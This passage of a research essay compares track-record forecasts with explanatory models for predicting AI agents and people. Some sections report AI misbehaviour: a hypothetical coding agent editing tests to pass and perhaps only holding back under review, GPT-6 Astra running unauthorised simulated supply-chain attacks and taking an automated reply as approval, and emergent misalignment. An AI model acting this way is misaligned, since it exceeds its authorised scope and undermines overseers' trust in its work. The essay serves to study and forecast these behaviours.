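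The evidence includes hundreds of forecasts but covers at most a dozen conflicts, so it is weaker than it looks. Forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together, and a different selection of conflicts might have given different percentages. Role-playing also required more people per forecast. In the 2002 study, 933 people produced 158 forecasts by role-playing, while 290 people produced 207 by unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong advocated role-playing and were also its main testers, so replications by other researchers would be valuable.

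Role-playing combines interpretation and counting. The organiser has to understand the parties well enough to write their roles, but can then repeat the role-play with new groups and count how often each decision occurs, without needing to explain why the parties act as they do. OpenAI's simulated deployment worked in a similar way, except that it used the unreleased model itself, whereas a student playing a union leader is only a rough substitute.

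None of these comparisons included a track-record model. A forecaster could easily have built one for the nurses' strike from the outcomes of earlier hospital pay disputes, and it might have beaten the role-players. The British Steel decision has no obvious set of similar past cases, so the forecaster would have had to choose between unaided judgement, game theory and some form of role-play.

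## Forecasting when the situation or the agent has changed

In most contests between experts and formulas, the new cases came from much the same population as the old ones. The best argument for understanding an agent applies under shift, when the situation or the agent has changed between the observed cases and the one being forecast. If the agent acted as it did because of the old conditions, its track record may be a poor guide once they change. A forecaster who correctly understands the causes of its behaviour can work out which parts of that behaviour will stay the same.

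### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in 1976, against the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. Suppose past data show that unemployment fell in years when inflation was high. A model fitted to those data implies that a government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise. But firms may have hired more workers in those years because the inflation surprised them, and they mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products. If the government announces that it will keep inflation high, people will expect it, wages will rise along with prices, and firms will have no reason to hire extra workers. The past correlation depended on expectations that the new policy changes.

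Lucas wanted economists to model things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences, and derive from them how people would behave under a new policy. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of forecasting revenue from a tax rate that nobody has tried. If consumers respond to a one-dollar tax as they would to any other one-dollar price increase, a forecaster can use data on past price changes. The forecast then depends on whether that assumption is true.

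The critique applies to the coding agent. Suppose reviewers have read every change to the test folder, the agent has edited tests in 1% of runs, and the engineers now plan to stop the reviews. The track record gives a forecast of 1%. An engineer who thinks the agent avoids editing tests because reviewers reject the edits might find that it gets stuck in 20% of runs and forecast a rate close to 20%. A colleague who thinks the agent is following instructions would stay at 1%. At least one of them is wrong, but they can't determine which from the 1% figure.

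A track-record model could estimate how review affects the agent's behaviour if only some past runs had been reviewed. If the engineers had skipped review in a random tenth of those runs, they could compare the two groups and add review as a feature of the model. Lucas's problem arises when the condition has never changed before, or has changed only along with something else, for example if reviewers had skipped only the easy tasks.

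### What past behaviour cannot settle

A natural reply to Lucas is that a careful observer can infer the causes from the record. Bellot and colleagues prove how far such inference can go, under assumptions that make the observer's job fairly easy. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, made up of causal mechanisms, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could make, its model gives each outcome the same probability as the real environment does. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has seen what follows from each decision.

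Then somebody intervenes and fixes a variable $Z$ at $z$. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all decisions but one.

Let $Y$ be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, let $c$ be the information the agent has when it decides, and let $P_d$ be the probabilities observed when it takes decision $d$. Under that decision, write $p_d$ for the probability that $Z$ equals $z$, $q_d$ for the probability that it does and the agent also has information $c$, and $m_d$ for the average utility in the cases where both hold. Theorem 1 states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, $d$ and $d^*$, for which

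$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+(1-p_d)}\;>\;\frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+(1-p_{d^*})}{q_{d^*}+(1-p_{d^*})} .$$

The left-hand fraction is the lowest value the agent could place on $d$ after the intervention, and the right-hand fraction is the highest value it could place on $d^*$. Where $Z$ already equalled $z$, the data show how each decision turned out. The other cases have a probability of $1-p_d$ (or $1-p_{d^*}$), and the data don't show how they would have turned out if $Z$ had been $z$. For those cases, the observer has to allow for the worst outcome with $d$ and the best with $d^*$. If $d$ still has the higher value, the agent won't choose $d^*$. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer can't rule out any decision, because for each one, some internal model fits all the data and would lead the agent to choose it.

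### Two models that fit the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Two of the types have healthy blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

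The table shows who recovers without the drug and who would recover with it according to two different internal models.

| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | No drug: A | No drug: B | Drug, model 1: A | Drug, model 1: B | Drug, model 2: A | Drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
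| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and they agree about types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing. They disagree about the types whose blood pressure the drug alters, so for patients on the drug, a system with model 1 would choose B and a system with model 2 would choose A.

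The system has no extra information about each patient here, so both denominators in the theorem equal 1 and the condition simplifies to

$$P_d(Z=z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(Z=z,\,Y=0)-1>0 .$$

To rule out A, the observer adds the share of patients who have healthy blood pressure and recover on B (0.4) to the share who have healthy blood pressure and don't recover on A (0.2), then subtracts 1. This gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so in the worst case B's expected recovery rate is 40 points below A's. The same calculation for ruling out B gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still raise both bounds, which would be −1 without any data.

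The outcome would be different if the drug changed little. Suppose 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure. Suppose also that 80% of all patients were in this group and recovered on B, while 30% were in it and recovered on A. Even if all of the other 10% recovered on A and none of them on B, B would lead by 80% to 40%, and the observer could be sure the system would choose B. Past behaviour is most informative about a new condition if that condition was already common.

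Observing the agent in several environments also helps, because it narrows the range of internal models that fit its behaviour. But if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed without learning how, the bounds go back to −1 and no amount of past data rules anything out.

### What the assumptions exclude

The assumption of competence excludes agents that are wrong about the effects of their own actions, such as a coding agent that expects nobody to notice its test edits when a script flags every one. The assumption of optimality excludes agents that act from habit, choose at random among decent options or run out of budget before they find the best one. The observer must also know the agent's goal, which excludes an agent that has learned to pursue something merely correlated with what its developers measured. The data must also cover every available decision, so the theorem doesn't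 apply to actions the agent has never taken.

Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes agents harder to predict. If the medical system's beliefs can differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own notion of health, which has at least a 90% chance of counting a patient as healthy when the intended measure does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between the system's goal and the intended one, both bounds fall to −1.

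These results weaken the argument for understanding, because the observer knows the medical system's goal and that it is competent, but still can't say what it will do. The observer doesn't know what the system believes about how blood pressure affects recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of how the factors influence one another tightens the bounds, and they see this as a reason to design or infer an AI system's world model instead of relying on its behaviour alone.

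The theorem covers every internal model that fits the data, however odd, so it is also less discouraging than it looks. A forecaster who finds some of those models more plausible than others can still give a probability, as in inverse planning, but needs evidence beyond that data to justify their priors.

### Carrying economic models to new gamblers and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether explanatory models do better after a shift, using data on how people value lotteries. Experimenters describe a lottery with two possible prizes and ask each participant which certain payment would be just as good. Someone who finds $40 for sure just as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing has a "certainty equivalent" of $40 for that lottery. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

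All four forecasters were statistical models. Two came from economics and were based on a decision rule. Under expected utility theory, people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The other two, a random forest and kernel regression, were "black boxes", flexible methods with no theory of how people choose.

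When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group of people, the black boxes were slightly more accurate for most groups. The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the new group's own answers, so a score of 1 means the transferred model did as well as the best model fitted to the new group.

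| Model | 5th percentile of scores | 95th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly. When transfer went badly, it went much worse for the forest.

The black boxes forecast poorly mainly because the lotteries were unfamiliar, and much less because the people had changed. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well, so quirks the forest had learned from the people it trained on can't be the main explanation. A random forest averages answers from its training data. If those answers never exceeded $50, it can't forecast that anybody would value a lottery at $200, whereas prospect theory has a formula that works for prizes of any size.

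If this result carries over to the coding agent, an account of how it decides should help more when a familiar agent faces an unfamiliar kind of task than when a different agent faces familiar tasks. The transfer test of ROTE, which represents an agent as a short program, is consistent with this. Its programs still predicted better than the alternatives when the same agent moved to a new grid.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, also cites a study of conditional cash transfers, payments to families who meet requirements such as keeping their children in school. In that study, models with an explicit economic structure gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black-box models did. The review adds that researchers need more evidence on how widely this holds. Lotteries are an unusually favourable case, because economists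 have spent decades refining theories of how people choose between them, and nobody has a comparable theory of coding agents.

### Predicting play in new games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested a theory on a much wider range of new situations. They told a language model, GPT-4o, to act like a particular kind of person, and used it to forecast what human players would do.

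They illustrate the difficulty with a game in which one player divides $20 with another. Suppose people usually give away between $6 and $9. A model told to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match these data very well, but the instruction can't be followed if there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is "self-interested but fair" might match the data equally well and could also play the $5 game. Holding back some of the $20 data for testing wouldn't reveal this difference; it would take a test on another game.

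Their main experiment started from a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus. A player who ignores the bonus asks for 20. One who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. According to the theory behind the game, people differ in how many of these steps they think through.

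Manning and Horton used it in four stages:

1. They wrote instructions for GPT-4o that corresponded to different depths of reasoning.
2. They found the mixture of instructions that best reproduced fewer than 200 human choices in the original game.
3. They checked the mixture on variants of the game for which human data already existed.
4. They forecast play in new games and then recruited people to play them.

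Among instructions that had no theory behind them, such as to imitate historical figures or personality types, some matched people's choices in one variant but failed in others.

In four new games with different ranges of numbers, the theory-based mixture had 53% to 73% less error than GPT-4o without special instructions. In some of these games, it also predicted new players' choices better than the most relevant published human data did. This second comparison is the closest the study comes to testing the mixture against a track record, since predicting from the published data means assuming that people will play as earlier players did in the most similar game.

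For the largest test, they defined 883,320 games by varying features such as the possible choices and the size of the bonus. Some of the games rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had preregistered the experiment and built the theory-based mixture months before the games existed. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o without instructions did. The ratio was 1.38 against a standard game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 against an established mathematical model of limited reasoning.

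The last comparison is the most interesting because that model also assumes that people reason to different depths. Evidently, neither the theory nor GPT-4o was enough on its own. GPT-4o's general knowledge of people may have helped with whatever the mathematical version left out.

This result doesn't show that track-record models forecast worse, though. Manning and Horton chose the mixture by fitting it to past human choices, so it combines a theory with a small track record. None of the three benchmarks in the large test was a statistical model trained on some of the 1,500 games and tested on the rest. Such a model might have done well, since the games share a small set of features, but it would have needed data from the new games, and the mixture used none. The test also covers only people's first attempt at a game.

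### Habits and intentions

The advantage of a track record also depends on whether the agent is acting from habit. In a 1998 review, the psychologists Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood combined earlier studies of how well people's past behaviour and stated intentions predict what they do later. Past behaviour was the better predictor of things people do often and in the same surroundings, such as fastening a seat belt, while intentions were better for things people do rarely or in changing surroundings, such as getting a flu vaccination.

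Their explanation is that repetition in a stable setting produces habits, which need little thought, while people in unfamiliar settings have to decide what to do. Someone who has driven to work every day for five years will probably drive tomorrow, even if she says she plans to cycle. If she moves to another city, her plans become more useful for predicting how she will travel to work.

The review compares people's track records with what they said about themselves, so it doesn't show that an outside observer's interpretation would predict behaviour as well as a stated intention. It also covers only people. A coding agent may have tendencies that resemble habits, but engineers would have to test whether those tendencies depend on familiar surroundings as human habits do.

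### New versions of a model

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the situation may stay the same while the agent changes. Engineers who use the model may keep their prompts, scaffold and tasks, but they still have to forecast an agent whose training nobody outside the developer knows in detail.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured one such change before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Earlier AI systems had attacked real targets outside the scope of cybersecurity tests, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Language models simulated the entire environment, so no attack reached a real system. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

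A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the victims rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed one without authorisation.

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

A forecaster who assumed that Astra would attack as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have underestimated its attack rate by a factor of more than four. One who assumed that the rate would rise by as much as it had between the previous two models would have predicted 12.6%, less than half the true figure. In OpenAI's simulated deployment study, however, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate on average as the simulation. An old version's rate can therefore be a reasonable first estimate for many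 behaviours but badly wrong for an important one.

The engineers can at least estimate how far to trust it. Andrews and colleagues provide a method for this, which they designed for any set of domains, and each version can count as one. Suppose the engineers have measured the rate of test edits in $n$ versions. For every pair of versions, they calculate how wrong they would have been if they had used one version's rate to forecast the other's, and note the largest error. If the new version comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance that a randomly chosen old version will forecast it with an error no larger than that is at least

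$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This is 9/11, or 82%, with ten versions but only a third with two, so the figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost no assurance about Astra.

New versions may also differ systematically from old ones, because developers change their training methods. Andrews and colleagues allow for this with a number $\Gamma$, which limits how much more or less likely any set of results can be under the new distribution than under the old. The guarantee then becomes $(n-1)/(n+\Gamma^2)$. With ten versions and a $\Gamma$ of 2, it drops from 82% to 64%. Forecasters can't determine the right value of $\Gamma$ from the old versions' data, so they need some understanding of what the developer has changed.

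That understanding could also have misled a forecaster about Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based on tests that included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A forecaster who took this as a description of Astra's character would have expected fewer unauthorised attacks in AISI's tests. The two findings are compatible, because Astra may keep to its limits more reliably in ordinary coding work and less reliably in a simulated hacking test.

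Astra's transcripts would also have been easy to misread. Astra attacked the most, but it often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An engineer might reasonably take these requests as a sign of caution. They received an automated reply telling Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

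AISI's main reservation about its results is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently in response. This is another possible shift, between the test and real use. Help Net Security also reports that AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing a new model, but sees finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an unsolved problem.

### Results that experts did not expect

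If understanding is supposed to help most with new behaviour, experts on AI systems should be able to anticipate some of it. Emergent misalignment is a discouraging case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't disclose. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who studied the effect later that year, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

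A track-record model would also have missed it. The original GPT-4o's record contained almost no behaviour of this kind, and writing code with security flaws isn't an obvious predictor of opinions about enslaving humans. One of Betley and colleagues' control experiments does support an explanation in hindsight. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write such code. Researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so its value for forecasting depends on whether it correctly predicts the effects of other kinds of training.

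Experts can also misjudge what a new model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so a forecast based on its record would also have been wrong.

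Some of the error may have come from the network rather than from AISI's view of the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models therefore faced a somewhat easier network than the one AISI had designed and used for its forecast.

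## Forecasting AI systems from their logs: readers against trained predictors

Meehl's successors had more than a hundred comparisons of clinicians with formulas. Only a handful of such comparisons exist for AI systems, and in those most like the clinical ones, language models read the logs. The studies with human forecasters are older and examined the more basic question of how people use an AI system's past behaviour to predict what it will do next.

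### Inferring a goal or copying a similar case

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues showed each of 147 people recruited online a selection of an agent's past actions and asked what the agent would do in nine new situations. The agents were simple planning programs, not language models. One moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was worth a fixed number of points. The other chose between four drug combinations for a simulated HIV patient, based on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

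A participant could work out the agent's goal and then how the agent would reach it. Lage and colleagues modelled this with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the observed actions the best available. Or the participant could find the most similar situation in the selection and copy what the agent did there, as one simple kind of track-record model does.

Afterwards, the participants described their method. In the HIV task, 78% described copying and only one person described anything like a goal. In the grid task, 27% described goals, 15% described copying, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The grid participants who described goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. But this difference comes from only 31 people, and anyone who had worked out what the agent was doing would also have found its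 goal easier to describe. Those who described goals also had the right kind of theory, since the agent was heading for tiles of a particular colour.

The researchers ran both methods as programs on the same nine questions. They had two selections of past actions for each task, one chosen to suit each program.

| Forecaster | HIV task | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| People, shown the selection that suits copying | 45% | 38% |
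| People, shown the selection that suits inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Copying program, with the selection that suits it | 67% | 78% |
| Goal-inferring program, with the selection that suits it | 78% | 100% |
| Random choice | 25% | 20% |

The programs led partly because the researchers picked questions on which each program did well with its own selection. When the researchers swapped the selections, the programs got only 11% to 33% right. People in the grid task did about equally well with either selection. Some also ignored the instructions, for example by concluding that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen when they had been told that only colours mattered to it.

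Later work on this problem has mostly tried to choose better examples to show people. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to pick the situations and actions that best show a user how an agent behaves overall.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People who use a language model have usually seen it answer some questions and have to guess which others it can answer correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard benchmarks.

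For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, they seemed to generalise as they would about a person. Someone who gets a basic question about colours wrong probably can't do advanced chemistry either, but we learn little about their chemistry if they get it right. Language models often don't fit this pattern. Llama-2 70B correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, but then failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

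A more capable model can therefore be a worse choice for someone who relies on such guesses. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with easier calculus too, and get wrong answers.

To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If $b$ is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

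$$y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

rescaled so that the maximum is 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how much it matters to distrust a wrong answer. An $\alpha$ of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and an $\alpha$ of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B the lowest, 0.466. At 99%, the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

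The reversal is interesting but may not hold up. The scores at 99% are very close together and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations are estimates from a statistical model of the respondents. People have also had two more years to get used to language models. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) extends the question from a single answer to a sequence of ten trials. Participants report their beliefs as they watch an AI system succeed or fail, and the paper compares 18 explanations of how they update those beliefs, including inertia, first impressions and stronger reactions to failures than to successes.

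Vafa and colleagues tested several ways of predicting whether a person would revise an estimate, using 492 new pairs of questions. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they fine-tuned on the earlier responses, reached an AUC of 0.81. A logistic regression with two inputs, whether the first answer was correct and whether both questions came from the same task, reached 0.69. GPT-4, a large model that read each case along with ten examples in its prompt, did worse than both, at 0.64. These were forecasts of people rather than AI systems.

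No published study appears to have compared people's forecasts from an AI system's logs with those of a statistical model fitted to the same logs. Lage and colleagues come close, but their agents were planning programs and their participants saw hand-picked actions. Jha and colleagues compared how well people and trained models predicted scripted agents in a small game, a setting that resembles a coding agent's logs even less. The evidence on language models' logs comes from studies in which another language model reads them.

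### Training a forecaster on repeated runs

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Mosh Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Asa Cooper Stickland compare readers with trained forecasters on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of forecaster see the question, reasoning and answer from one run, then forecast two things about the model's behaviour in other runs.

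One is *rerun consistency*, the chance that the model would give the same answer if it ran again on the same question. The researchers ran the model ten times on each question to find out. If $c$ of $n$ usable runs gave the same answer as the run in question, its label is

$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}.$$

Subtracting 1 leaves out the run itself. If seven of ten runs answered "true" and three answered "false", each "true" run gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, and each "false" run gets 2/9, or 0.22.

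The other is *counterfactual sensitivity*, which is how much the answer depends on one part of the question. The researchers deleted that part, ran the model ten more times, and measured how far the share of runs with the original answer fell:

$$\frac{c_{\text{orig}}-c_{-s}}{c_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{orig}}$ is the share of runs that gave the model's answer with the full question, and $c_{-s}$ is the share without part $s$. If the model gave its answer in 90% of runs with the full question and 30% without one piece of evidence, that piece gets a label of 0.67. They set negative values to zero, and used only questions on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary randomness wouldn't look like an effect of the deletion.

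The trained forecaster was a copy of the target model with an added component that outputs a number. It was fine-tuned on thousands of runs with these labels. The readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the same run and a description of the task but no labelled examples. Levy and colleagues tried three prompts on each reader and kept the one that did best on a slice of the test data, which helps the readers slightly.

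They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. This measures something close to discrimination but does not measure calibration. The questions were factual claims to check against Wikipedia evidence from the FEVEROUS dataset, artificial logic puzzles from RuleTaker, and mathematical word problems from TreeCut. Qwen's runs on TreeCut were too long to include.

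| Target model and forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |

The trained forecaster beat the readers in every comparison and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Its lead was large for rerun consistency, but only 0.041 over Claude for counterfactual sensitivity on OLMo (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.068).

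### What the forecaster learned

Levy and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning contains information about its future behaviour that people miss when they read it as ordinary English. Reasoning models often leave out things that influenced their answers, and Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Goldberg had earlier found that these models don't use their intermediate steps as a human reader would expect.

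Their experiments with reduced versions of the forecaster support this argument in the case of rerun consistency. A forecaster trained on questions alone reached 0.348 for OLMo. Adding the reasoning and the answer raised this to 0.568, a large gain. The frontier readers had access to everything and still did slightly worse than the question-only version, which had learned only which questions tend to produce unstable answers.

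One version started from random weights, so it had learned no English before training on the labelled runs. It reached 0.477, also well above both readers. It may have picked up on fairly crude signs, such as the length of the reasoning or how often the model repeated itself. The study includes no regression on a few such features for comparison, so it doesn't show whether engineers need a fine-tuned language model to get these results.

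The evidence that the reasoning contains hidden information is much weaker for counterfactual sensitivity. When Levy and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the rest of the forecaster's input in the same arrangement, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, although they write that removing it hurts both forecasts substantially. Most of what the forecaster needed was in the question and the answer. That may also be why the readers did much better on this task, since anyone who understands a logic puzzle can see which statements the answer depends on.

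The target model, OLMo, did poorly when the researchers asked it to read its own runs and forecast its consistency. It scored −0.025 or 0.159, depending on how they presented the run.

### New kinds of question

Results differ widely between datasets, which the overall scores don't show. The next table gives the OLMo results for each dataset and adds a transfer test. For this test, the researchers trained a forecaster on two datasets and tested it on the third, before and after fine-tuning it on examples from the third. The last column gives the better of the two readers' scores.

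| Forecast and dataset | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | Same, after fine-tuning | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Consistency, RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 |
| Consistency, TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 |
| Sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.660 | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.668 | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
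| Sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.840 | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |

On a dataset it had never seen, the trained forecaster lost to both readers in the same five of the six rows. After fine-tuning on that dataset, it won five of the six. Levy and colleagues report the transfer scores and the readers' scores separately and don't compare them. The comparison matters for choosing between the two methods because a reader needs no labelled runs, while fine-tuning the forecaster took more than a thousand labelled questions from the new dataset. Each question was run ten times and, for sensitivity, ten more times for every part deleted.

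The trained forecaster generalised to a new kind of claim in a familiar format, but not to a new kind of problem. When it was trained on FEVEROUS claims other than numerical ones and tested on numerical ones without any fine-tuning, it beat both readers on both forecasts. For consistency, it scored 0.311, compared with 0.223 for GPT-5.4 and 0.173 for Claude.

The first row of the table also shows that readers can sometimes compete with trained predictors. On FEVEROUS, Claude ranked runs by consistency slightly better than the fully trained forecaster did. Most of the forecaster's overall lead on consistency came from the logic puzzles, where Claude's forecasts were almost unrelated to the results.

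A further experiment added to the question a hint suggesting a particular answer. The forecasters saw a run with the hint and had to estimate the probability that the model would have answered differently without it. The test had 610 runs, with two hint wordings that didn't occur in training.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on deletions first, then on hints | 0.800 | 0.817 |
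| Trained on hints only | 0.732 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.668 | 0.680 |

Claude beat the forecaster trained only on hints by rank correlation, but lost to it by ordinary correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences between forecasts. The order of the top three could easily be due to chance, because the 610 runs came from only 122 original questions and the study gives no margin of error for this test. The results do show that a good reader can do about as well as a trained forecaster at judging whether a visible hint changed the answer.

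All of these forecasts are about answers to questions rather than what an agent does with its tools. The engineers could adapt the method to their coding agent by running each task ten times, recording the share of runs with a test edit, and training a forecaster to predict that share from a single transcript. This would work best for fairly common actions, because ten runs can't distinguish a 1% rate from zero. For rare actions, the engineers would still need to extrapolate from near misses, using a method like the one Jones and colleagues developed.

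### Predicting a stranger's next move

An engineer working with a new agent has few of its runs to learn from but may have many from other agents. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, studied this situation in two simple games. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and in some versions the money loses value with each round. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of an item, often without knowing what it is worth to the other. Each offer comes with a written message. The forecaster sees the offers and messages but never the agent's code, prompt or private reasoning, so it has less information than an engineer with full logs.

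The training data came from a tournament of more than 60,000 games between 13 language models that all had the same instructions. The test used 91 agents that student teams built for a competition in December 2025. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its Lite version but differed in their prompts and in the rules written around the model. Only 34 teams took part, and each team's revised versions count as separate agents, so the 91 aren't fully independent.

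For each test agent, the forecaster got $K$ of its earlier games, with $K$ from 0 to 16, and had to predict its decisions in others. Shapira and colleagues compared three methods:

1. Direct prompting gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the $K$ earlier ones and asked what the agent would do. This makes Gemini a reader, with a few examples of the agent's past decisions to learn from.
2. A tabular model put each decision in a row, with columns for the offer, the round, the previous offers and so on, and five numbers summarising the messages. It learned from up to 3,000 decisions by the tournament models as well as the $K$ games, and a further column marked which agent had made each decision.
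3. An extended tabular model added columns from a small language model that had read the same game. The researchers threw away the small model's answer and kept its hidden state, the internal numbers from which it would have produced one.

The table gives the results for 16 earlier games. AUC measures how well the forecasts separate accepted offers from rejected ones. $R^2$ measures how well they predict the size of the next offer, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average offer, and a negative value is worse than that. The last row gives the best score in each column among three small language models.

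| Method | Accept or reject, bargaining | Accept or reject, negotiation | Next offer, bargaining | Next offer, negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.770 | 0.785 | −0.3 | 0.506 |
| Tabular model | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.622 | 0.857 |
| Tabular model with hidden states | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.676 | 0.862 |

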